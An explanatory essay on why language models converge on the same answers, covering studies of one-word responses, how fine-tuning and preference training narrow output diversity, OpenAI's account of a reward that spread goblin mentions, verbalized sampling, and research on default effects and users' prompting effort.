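Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it for a random city. Valparaíso is hardly the average city, and it can't be the one people write about most. *The One-Word Census*, by Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech, tests on a much larger scale whether the answers models give most often are just the most common words. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and counted the one-word answers.

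The models named "oak" 95 per cent of the time when asked for a tree, "hammer" 95 per cent of the time when asked for a tool and "rose" 92 per cent of the time when asked for a flower. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses. When the models could pick any word, they picked "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. The one-word limit doesn't seem to cause these preferences, since "oak" was just as dominant when Parikh let the models reply at any length.

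Parikh then looked up the answers in a general English word-frequency list. The models' top answer was the most common English word among their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but it accounted for 4 of the 828 vegetables. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked freely. A program that drew from the models' answers in proportion to word frequency would choose the top answer 12 per cent of the time on average, whereas the models chose it 63 per cent of the time.

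This rules out the crudest version of the averaging claim, in which models repeat whatever is common. A well-fitted model would match what people write after "Name a tree" rather than overall word frequencies, and people also name some trees more often than others.

For that comparison, Parikh used lists that American undergraduates made around 2004, naming as many members of each category as they could. Only each student's first answer was counted. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that the two sources shared. On average, the top answer in a category made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. "Oak" was the first tree for 31 per cent of students. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14 per cent of them but made up 3 of the models' 828 answers. Countries were one of the two exceptions, because two thirds of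 the students named their own first.

The comparison is loose, because the students wrote lists while the models answered a single question. The shared categories also tend to have an obvious favourite. Even so, people's answers were much more varied. When Parikh gave each model one vote in the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

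In the same comparison, 92 per cent of the models' votes went to answers that at least one student also gave, but models and students shared a favourite in only 5 of the 14 categories. A lower temperature would make the human favourite more common without replacing it. Sharpening therefore can't explain the other nine categories, unless the people whose writing trained the models had different favourites from these students.

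The models also differ a good deal from one another. Parikh scored each by its surprisal, the average of −log₂ of the share of all the other models' answers that matched its own. Each additional bit means the answers were half as common among the other models. Scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4, which 32 per cent of the time gave an answer that no other model gave. The large companies' assistants mostly scored near the bottom, while lightly trained models and ones tuned to play a character scored near the top.

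Some models score high because they sample widely. WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94 when Parikh requested a temperature of zero, so its first choices were conventional. For 47 of the 105 models, the request made no difference to how varied the answers were. Other models have unusual favourites. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as its cheese all eight times. But most models that avoid the most common answer give the same alternative. When they named an inventor other than Edison, they named Tesla 95 per cent of the time.

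### When the favourites appear

Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits. Both were built from the same base model, so the difference must come from later training. To find the training stage at which convergence begins, Parikh tested open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage.

The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. In OLMo 3.1, a model with 32 billion parameters, the share of answers that matched those the 105 models gave most often rose from 23 per cent to 54 per cent at that stage. It rose only to 58 per cent after preference training, then fell to 57 per cent after reinforcement learning.

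Some of that jump comes from learning to answer questions, since a base model may continue "Name a tree" with another instruction. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities the models assigned to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the common favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that percentage in OLMo 3.1, but it did increase the favourites' share of the probability.

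The OLMo 3.1 base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning it was the most common choice, at 14 per cent. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of those, a made-up tool returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. Parikh treats this as a correlation and has not shown that those examples caused the increase.

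Fortier and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning data directly by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they tested later (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images they expected the model to favour. The model still produced clear favourites for four of the five topics, such as a river for time and a shadow for doubt, so learning the format of an answer was enough to bring out these favourites.

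The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the new metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image rose to 48 to 92 per cent of the answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1 to 12 per cent. Training on food metaphors, which the model had never produced, did not lead it to adopt them. After training on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model still most often compared time to a river.

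The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify favourites but cannot introduce them. Their own follow-up weakens the claim that it cannot introduce them, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor in a set of about a thousand examples were enough to implant it. A single copy was not enough, even though training passed over the data about fourteen times. But commercial fine-tuning sets are far larger and may well repeat certain phrases thousands of times. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of writing.

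Fortier and colleagues also prompted three base models, which had not been fine-tuned. When the prompt was just the start of a sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the continuations were messy and varied, comparing time to things such as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, Llama compared time to a river 87 per cent of the time, while OLMo and Qwen compared it to a thief 85 and 76 per cent of the time, respectively. Metaphors for hope were more varied, but the most common were a light, a candle and a lighthouse.

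Examples in the prompt had a similar effect. When the prompt included three well-worn metaphors, 99 per cent of Llama's metaphors for time compared it to a river or a thief. With three less conventional examples, 29 per cent did, and the rest used 26 different images.

A good predictor of text should behave this way. A fourth cliché is a sensible guess after three, as is assistant-like text after a cheerful offer of help. But recent base models were probably trained on a good deal of assistant text, which complicates the claim that the favourites come from human writing. The researchers suspect this of Qwen, which needed the least prompting to converge.

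Base models are less repetitive than assistants, at least with a plain prompt. If predicting text amounted to averaging it, the two would be equally repetitive. Base models do already lean towards many of the answers that assistants give. Fine-tuning appears to fix the model in the role of an assistant, where those answers are likely.

### Too narrow and too varied

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more varied. Supervised fine-tuning normally minimises cross-entropy too, so with enough examples from a group of people, a model should become as varied as that group. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a version of this. They measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same request match. For the hundred writers above, it is 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 20 × 0.01², or about 25 per cent. Their theorem limits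 how far the model's figure can be from the people's:

*|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL*

C is the chance of a match, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds the minimum. If that excess is 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most 10 percentage points. With too few examples, the excess is larger, and the model's chance of a match can be too high or too low. In experiments with artificial languages, small models were too varied in some cases and too repetitive in others.

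The researchers then fine-tuned four small assistants on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, when any of three models answered a question twice in the role of the same demographic group, its two answers were 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two real people's answers. The fourth model was close to the human rate. A small amount of fine-tuning made its answers match more often, at 2.2 times the human rate on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were typically within 10 per cent of the human rate on every survey.

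When the same four assistants solved programming problems, the two Qwen models wrote programs with more varied structures than human programmers did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions then moved all four closer to the human level of variety.

This result depends on having many answers from the people whose variety the model should match, and on a training objective that rewards matching it. Preference training has a different objective. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had preference training was markedly worse.

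## How training on human judgements narrows what models write

A model has to be as varied as a group of writers to match them, but it can please raters without that variety, because giving everyone the same excellent answer scores as well as giving each person a different excellent answer. Developers shift the training goal from matching writers to pleasing raters during post-training, which usually has three stages.

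### From examples to rewards

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, still penalises a model for failing to match text, but a request may come with only one example answer. The penalty is then lowest for a model that gives that answer with certainty (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*). In practice a model sees many similar requests with different answers, so how much variety survives depends on who wrote the examples.

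In preference training, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, while penalising it for straying too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, has the same goal but skips the reward model. Nobody in this process compares large numbers of answers to the same request, so a rater who enjoys a joke can't know that everybody else will get the same one.

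The last stage of training is usually reinforcement learning with rewards set by a program that checks, for example, whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. A correct solution earns the same reward however often the model has produced it, so finding another method earns no extra reward.

### The raters' taste for the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that mode collapse comes partly from the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better. Raters with these habits would prefer familiar-sounding answers even when the alternatives were just as good, a tendency called typicality bias. Its effect on a model follows from the mathematics of preference training.

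The penalty for straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the starting one, multiplied by a number, β, that sets its strength. Preference training therefore maximises

*average reward − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y))*

Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability for answer y, p(y) is the trained model's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any improvement, so reward(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

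*p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(reward(y)/β)*

where ∝ means "in proportion to", since the probabilities must still add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues then assume that the reward consists of an answer's true quality plus a bonus for likely text:

*reward(y) = quality(y) + α ln p₀(y)*

The number α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this reward into the previous formula gives

*p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(y)/β)*

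If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves the starting probabilities raised to a power that is greater than one whenever raters have any typicality bias.

Suppose a starting model compares time to a river, a thief or a weaver, raters consider the three equally good, and α is twice β. The power is then 3.

| Image | Starting probability | Cubed | After training |
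|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.885 |
| Thief | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.111 |
| Weaver | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The river goes from twice as likely as the thief to eight times as likely, and the effective number of images falls from 2.5 to 1.5. Lowering the temperature to one third would have the same effect on a list of three tokens, but someone can change that setting back, whereas training changes the model.

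To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had scored separately for correctness and helpfulness. They picked 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had the same correctness score. They then used two base models to compute how likely each answer was. Each standard deviation of difference in likelihood raised the odds that the likelier answer had the higher helpfulness score by 42 to 47 per cent. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other.

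They also ran a simpler check with five base models and four sets of preference data. In 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, the base models gave the higher probability to the answer that raters preferred, against 50 per cent by chance. GPT-4 was the rater in one of the sets, so language models may have a similar bias when used as raters.

The bias looks real, but its size is uncertain. Correctness is only one part of quality, and a clear, well-organised answer may be both more likely and more helpful, so some of what the estimate counts as bias may be good judgement. The researchers also measured the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Averaging makes the bonus n times smaller for an answer of n tokens. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the power would be 6.7 for a one-token answer but only about 1.06 for a hundred-token answer. Typicality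 bias could therefore explain much of the sameness in one-word answers but rather little in a long LinkedIn post, unless the penalty for straying is very weak.

Even a small bias of this kind makes it harder to say whether the model or the way people use it is to blame. The preference for the familiar comes from people, but they are raters working for the developer, and training builds their preference into the model's probabilities. A user who doesn't share that preference will still get a familiar answer when asking for a post about a new job. More ratings won't help because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly also reproduces their bias perfectly.

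### How small majorities become large ones

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the same formula in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* to argue that preference training would narrow a model's answers even if raters had no bias.

Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 80 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is ln 4. Training then multiplies the model's starting odds of giving A rather than B by e^(ln 4/β), which equals 4^(1/β). Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the multiplier is 4^10, which is more than a million. The table shows how often a fully trained model would give answer A if both answers were equally likely at the start.

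| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The ratings in this example accurately show that one person in five prefers B, but the model will almost never write it. Similarly, if a slight majority of raters prefer one of two synonyms, the model could almost stop using the other.

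Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as counteracting collapse. It is right on the narrow point of the penalty's effect. In the table, a stronger penalty brings the model's output closer to the raters' real proportions, and with no penalty the model would always write A.

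But this objection doesn't answer a more specific criticism from Slocum and colleagues, which is that the same KL penalty both keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its answers varied. A developer who raises β to 1 to preserve variety also prevents the model from learning much. They propose separate settings for the two effects, so that a developer could encourage variety without limiting how much the model learns.

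If the raters, or the program checking the answers, score all good answers equally, the rewards cancel out and the good answers keep their relative proportions from the starting model. An answer that was already far more likely than the others therefore stays that way. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that with equal rewards and a weak penalty for departing from the starting model, the training objective itself specifies a concentrated set of answers, so a better algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

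All these formulas describe the result of training a model until no further improvement is possible. Developers stop long before that point, so the formulas predict the direction of change but not how much variety a real model loses.

### What OLMo 3 lost at each stage

OLMo 3 is one of the few model families in which outsiders can measure the loss of diversity, because its developers released copies from every stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from maths problems to stories. They drew 16 answers to every prompt and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

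The copies belong to three lineages with the same base model. The Think models reason step by step before answering, which they learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct models answer directly and learned from examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models had reinforcement learning without any prior fine-tuning or preference training. The numbers are percentages of the base model's variety.

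| Lineage | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Preference training hardly affected Think, probably because fine-tuning had left it so little variety to lose. Instruct still had some, and preference training removed much of it. The same method can therefore look harmless or destructive depending on the training that came before it. A plausible reason for Think's early loss is that its fine-tuning examples were narrow. Instruct's history supports this, because it began as a copy of the fine-tuned Think model and regained part of the lost variety through further fine-tuning on broader examples. The 38 per cent is therefore the net result of a large loss and a partial recovery, and the two lineages aren't independent.

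RL-Zero's 93 per cent is less encouraging than it looks. Training rewarded these models for tasks such as maths, code and following instructions, but not for writing better stories. They kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. On a set of school maths problems, they got 50 to 61 per cent right at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

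Some of the lost variety was worth losing, because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained among correct answers alone, using six tasks with checkable answers.

| Task | Loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Maths problems | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
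| Short programs (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

On HumanEval, more than 90% of the apparent collapse in diversity came from the disappearance of wrong programs. For maths, the figure is about 40%. We can't do the same calculation for a poem or a job announcement, because nobody can mark one as incorrect.

Of the 15 tasks, story writing is the closest to the writing that readers complain about. The base model's 16 continuations of a story prompt amounted to 6.9 effectively different ones. After post-training, the number fell to about 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. But Think's vocabulary became much more varied, its score rising from 0.23 to 0.80. Think produced similar stories in different words, which would make the sameness hard to notice in any single story.

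For *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off more than 3,300 human stories partway through and had a larger OLMo model finish them at four stages of its training. Human writers alternate between dwelling on a subject and jumping to a new one. The base model's jumps were 8 per cent more even than the human writers', and after fine-tuning they were 15 per cent more even. Preference training made them more even still. Neutral sentences also replaced surprise and conflict. The stories came from The New Yorker and from a website where anyone can post, and their original endings differed greatly in style. By the end of post-training, more than 90 per cent of that difference had disappeared from the model's endings, even though the model had the opening of each story to imitate.

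### Hidden in the base model or added later

These losses don't necessarily contradict Fortier and colleagues, who argue that convergence is latent in base models because a cheerful assistant's opening was enough to bring it out. The losses measure how much variety disappeared at each stage, not where the surviving answers came from. If fine-tuning fixes the model in the role of an assistant, variety collapses at that stage even though the answers typical of an assistant were already in the base model.

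Other results from Fortier and colleagues fit this account. They gave the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to OLMo and Tülu models after each stage of training. Answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more so. The requests that got the most similar answers after fine-tuning were almost exactly the ones that did at the end. However, the most common image for a topic sometimes changed between the base, fine-tuned and finished versions of a Llama model, which sharpening alone can't cause.

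A direct test would give a base model an assistant's opening, record its probabilities for a set of equally good answers, and record them again after each stage of training. If post-training only amplifies what was already there, a graph of the new log-probabilities against the old ones should be a straight line, with a slope equal to the power in Zhang and colleagues' formula. Answers that training had introduced would lie far above the line. Parikh's comparison of favourites before and after fine-tuning is a partial version of this test, but it covers only single words and doesn't separate the effect of adopting the assistant's role from sharpening within that role.

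### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT's tone had become oddly familiar, and a safety researcher at OpenAI noticed that it kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4.

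Nerdy, a personality that users could select if they wanted a playful, enthusiastic assistant, produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned them.

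The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made the model mention the creatures more often. In its account, some of those outputs were then used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics.

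OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the opening: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

OpenAI was investigating its own product, and it reports relative increases without saying how common goblins were before. Still, averaging human writing would not put goblins into advice about software. A third of the mentions of goblins were in responses that didn't use the Nerdy personality. The habit came from a reward designed for another purpose, and it made ChatGPT's answers more alike and further from human writing.

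The stock characters of AI fiction may have a similar origin. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines 20,000 stories by language models. The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2 per cent of them, "keeper" in 48.1 per cent and the name Elias in 26.5 per cent. Li and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced such recurring names, places and jobs to preference data rather than to the text base models learn from.

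### Asking for several answers at once

If post-training has hidden the base model's variety without destroying it, a different kind of request might bring it back. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. When asked for a joke about coffee, it tells one particular joke, about a coffee that files a police report because it got mugged, but when asked for five jokes, it lists five different ones. They also ask for the probability of each joke, hoping that the model will reproduce something like the range it learned from human text. They call this verbalized sampling.

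They tried it on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The scores below are average distances between the answers' embeddings, multiplied by 100.

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Human raters also found the results more varied, though they saw hardly any difference for jokes. A language model judge scored the poems about the same as before and the stories slightly lower. In a test on models from different training stages, the method recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's variety.

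Asking for five answers alone accounted for nearly nine tenths of the improvement for jokes, about two thirds for poems and about three fifths for stories. Asking for the probabilities as well accounted for the rest.

Even that advantage may not be general. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, studied how to get as many different good answers as possible from 18 open models. They counted only distinct answers, weighted by quality, and found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers, or worse. Many of the models were small, and Zhang and colleagues had found that larger models benefit more, so both results could be right. But someone who wants variety can apparently get most of it by asking for a list without probabilities.

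Karouzos and colleagues conclude that collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is in use. Their experiment shows only that variety didn't return when they stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering. They didn't try asking for lists, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that lists recover a good part of the variety that a single request misses. But users still have to choose from the list. If a thousand job-changers each ask for five posts and publish the first, their posts may be as alike as if each had asked for only one.

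Enough one-sided training can also stop prompts from working. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one side in everyday choices between cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models soon took that side by default. After more training, they did so even when explicitly told to answer from the other side, mostly because they could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the other view. Extra training in recognising the two views restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. Real assistants learn from far more mixed data, so the experiment shows what heavy one-sided training can do rather than how any product behaves. It suggests that a narrow default and an inability to write anything else are separate problems, and that a developer could fix the inability while keeping the default.

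### Why developers accept the loss

Dierking and colleagues describe narrowing as the intended effect of post-training, which developers use to make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare. No company could sell a base model as an assistant, because it might continue a request for medical advice with a careful answer, a joke or another question.

The gains in quality are also large. A language model comparing the OLMo 3 stories chose those from the finished Think and Instruct models over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Each person who asks for a story is better off with the finished model. The loss of variety appears only when someone reads many of the stories together, so developers who compare answers one pair at a time will miss it.

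Following the majority can improve individual answers. Slocum and colleagues trained models on preference data in which raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably carelessness or chance. Amplifying the majority removes such noise. In their experiments, quality began to fall as they moved towards representing all preferences in proportion. Raising the temperature, the easiest alternative, was worse. At a temperature of 1.4, one of their model's two-sentence stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of computer code.

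Developers have their own reason to want variety. They often run a model many times on a hard problem and take the most common answer, which works best when the attempts differ. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 3 that each solved about 49 per cent of a set of algebra problems at the first attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score by 15 points for the version whose correct solutions were twice as varied, and by 7 points for the other.

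## What users leave for the model to decide

Post-training narrows what a model writes by default, but users can usually still ask for something else. So how similar the finished texts are also depends on how much users specify and what they do with the reply. Someone who requests "a LinkedIn post about my new job" has chosen the subject and the website, but has left the model to decide the length, the tone, the opening line and whether to thank a former manager. They can reconsider these choices once the draft arrives, but people are often slow to change something that already exists.

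### Why people stick with preset options

Behavioural scientists have studied this reluctance for decades, mostly with choices in which one option takes effect unless a person picks another. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people to imagine they had just moved to a new state and to say whether they would be organ donors. The share who said they would was 42 per cent when the state presumed they were not donors, 82 per cent when it presumed they were, and 79 per cent when it presumed neither.

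The gap was even wider in European records. In countries where people had to opt in, between 4 and 28 per cent were registered donors, compared with 86 to nearly 100 per cent where they had to opt out. Actual donations differed much less, because families, doctors and hospitals also affect whether a donation takes place. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presuming consent raised donations by about 16 per cent. A default can change what people have nominally agreed to far more than it changes the outcome.

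There are three common explanations for why people keep a preset option. Keeping it saves effort, including the effort of working out what they want. They may also take it as a recommendation from whoever set it. It can also become the reference point, so that switching feels like giving something up, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Effort can't explain much of the result in the organ donor experiment, where changing the answer took one click.

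Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tried to separate the three. They told 190 people that a contractor had fitted either incandescent or energy-saving bulbs during a renovation and would swap them for free. The incandescent bulb was chosen by 44 per cent of people when it was already installed and 20 per cent when it wasn't. When listing their thoughts before choosing, participants tended to think of the installed bulb's advantages first and to list more of them, and this difference accounted statistically for the effect. People who said they had chosen the easier option, or the one the contractor seemed to want, were no more likely to keep the installed bulb. However, people may not know why they chose something, so these self-reports are weak evidence against effort and recommendation. The replication study *People make inferences from policy decisions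 regarding default options*, with 602 Americans, did find that people treat preset options as recommendations.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 58 sets of results from 73,675 people, gives the most useful estimate of the overall effect of defaults. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. The effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 of the 58 cases, indistinguishable from zero in ten and negative in two. It was larger in studies where independent coders thought the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo. How easy it was to switch made no detectable difference, but few of the experiments varied this.

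Replications have also been mixed. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) reproduced the organ donor result but found no effect when they repeated an experiment from *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002). Decision time may be one reason for such differences. *The Limits of Defaults*, which combines several experiments, reports that preset options had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer.

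### From a preset option to a draft

An AI draft is much like a preset option. Users keep it by doing nothing, which suits the many people who use an assistant because they are in a hurry. It may also look like a recommendation, since the user presumably turned to the system because it writes well. Once someone has read a fluent opening sentence, they may judge their own clumsier one against it, as the participants did with the light bulbs.

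But an organ donor form shows both answers, while a person who gets a post beginning "I'm thrilled to announce" sees no other openings and may not notice that there was a choice to make. Switching also takes more than a click, since the user has to think of a replacement or write another prompt. Both differences should make drafts harder to depart from than the preset options in most experiments.

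Other differences suggest the opposite. A draft responds to what the user asked for, and the user can easily change parts of it. Keeping it may also reflect a real preference, just as most people in the organ donor experiment would have agreed to donate without any nudge. So the 27-percentage-point figure doesn't carry over to drafts. A closer test would give some people one draft and others five in random order, then compare how similar the published posts were within each group.

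### The cost of explaining yourself

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, show mathematically that texts can become more alike even if users know exactly what they want and what the AI will do. In their model, each user's preferred version of a text is a point on a scale, such as one from dry to gushing. Preferences follow a bell curve around the population's average. The AI has access to this curve but not to any individual user's position on it.

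Users can tell the AI about their preference through prompts, examples and edits, which the researchers treat as a single message. The message equals the true preference plus some random noise, and a user who takes more trouble sends a less noisy one. The AI then produces the text with the smallest expected squared distance from what the user wants:

*text = w × message + (1 − w) × average preference*

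*w = variance of preferences / (variance of preferences + variance of the noise)*

A precise message gets a weight close to 1. If the message says nothing, w is 0 and the user receives the population's average, which is the default. Users choose how precise to be by minimising

*squared error + λ × information in the message*

The information a user conveys is ½ ln(1 + variance of preferences / variance of the noise), a standard measure of how much a message reduces uncertainty. λ is the weight placed on the effort of conveying it. It is high for someone who is in a rush or has an awkward tool, and low for someone who cares a lot about the result. Perfect precision would take infinite effort. Users can also get exactly what they want by writing the text themselves, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

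Here are the best choices for five users when preferences have a variance of 1, λ is 1 and everyone uses the AI.

| User's distance from the average | Average distance of the text they get | Squared error | Cost of explaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 2.5 | 2.06 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 1.21 |

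Everyone within about 0.87 of the average does best by explaining nothing. With these numbers that is 61 per cent of users, and they all get the same text. People further out explain themselves only partly, so their texts are still closer to the average than they would like. If writing unaided carried a penalty of 1.15, only the last user in the table would do it.

The user at 0.85 gets the text furthest from what they wanted, rather than the most ordinary or most eccentric user. Their taste is distinctive enough for the default to fit badly, but not quite distinctive enough to make explaining it worthwhile. Among a thousand people changing jobs, this might be someone who finds the standard announcement rather gushing but posts it anyway.

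Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, the texts vary less than the preferences behind them, and that the loss grows as explaining those preferences to the AI takes more effort. If explaining takes almost no effort, the variety returns. Some of it can also return when explaining takes a lot of effort, provided that people can work alone, because those with the most unusual preferences stop using the AI.

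The model deliberately assumes a flawless AI, so it shows that users' choices alone can cause convergence. Real assistants, which overuse images such as goblins and lighthouses, don't accurately reflect what the public wants. Castro and colleagues also study an AI that underestimates how much preferences vary, as post-training might make a real one do. This hardly affects people with common tastes, who accept the default anyway, and nearly all the harm falls on people with unusual tastes. In many cases, the best AI for users as a whole would overestimate how much their tastes vary.

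A slightly off-centre AI default is harder to detect. If the default moves a little towards gushing, nearly half of users get a better fit and slightly more than half get a worse one, so average satisfaction barely changes. But every text that relies on the default becomes a little more gushing. A company that tracked only user satisfaction could miss this shift in what all its users publish.

Texts can also become more alike over time if each generation of AI learns from texts written with the previous one. Getting a result that differs from the average then takes more effort, so more people accept the average. If there is a limit to how unusual anyone's preferences are and everyone writes with AI, the texts eventually become identical. People who write without AI prevent this by adding variety back to the training data.

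These results assume that users know the default in advance, weigh their effort correctly, and differ in taste in only one respect. Real users may not realise how common their draft is, and would then explain themselves even less than the model predicts. They may also overestimate the work of writing another prompt, or enjoy tinkering with prompts.

### Guessing from a vague prompt

A simpler calculation, using invented numbers, illustrates how much variety a vague prompt can remove. Unlike Castro and colleagues' users, everyone in this example sends an equally vague prompt.

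Suppose that users' tastes have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that each prompt conveys the user's taste plus noise with a variance of v. The prompts then have a variance of 1 + v. The model's best guess at a user's taste is the prompt's value divided by 1 + v, because only that fraction of the variation between prompts reflects real differences in taste. Dividing a set of numbers by 1 + v divides their variance by (1 + v)², so the variance of the guesses is

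*(1 + v) / (1 + v)² = 1 / (1 + v)*

| Noise variance (v) | Variance of the texts | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With v = 4, the texts keep only a fifth of the variance in people's tastes. The model has learned how varied people are, but it produces the guess that, given that variation, will disappoint each of them least.

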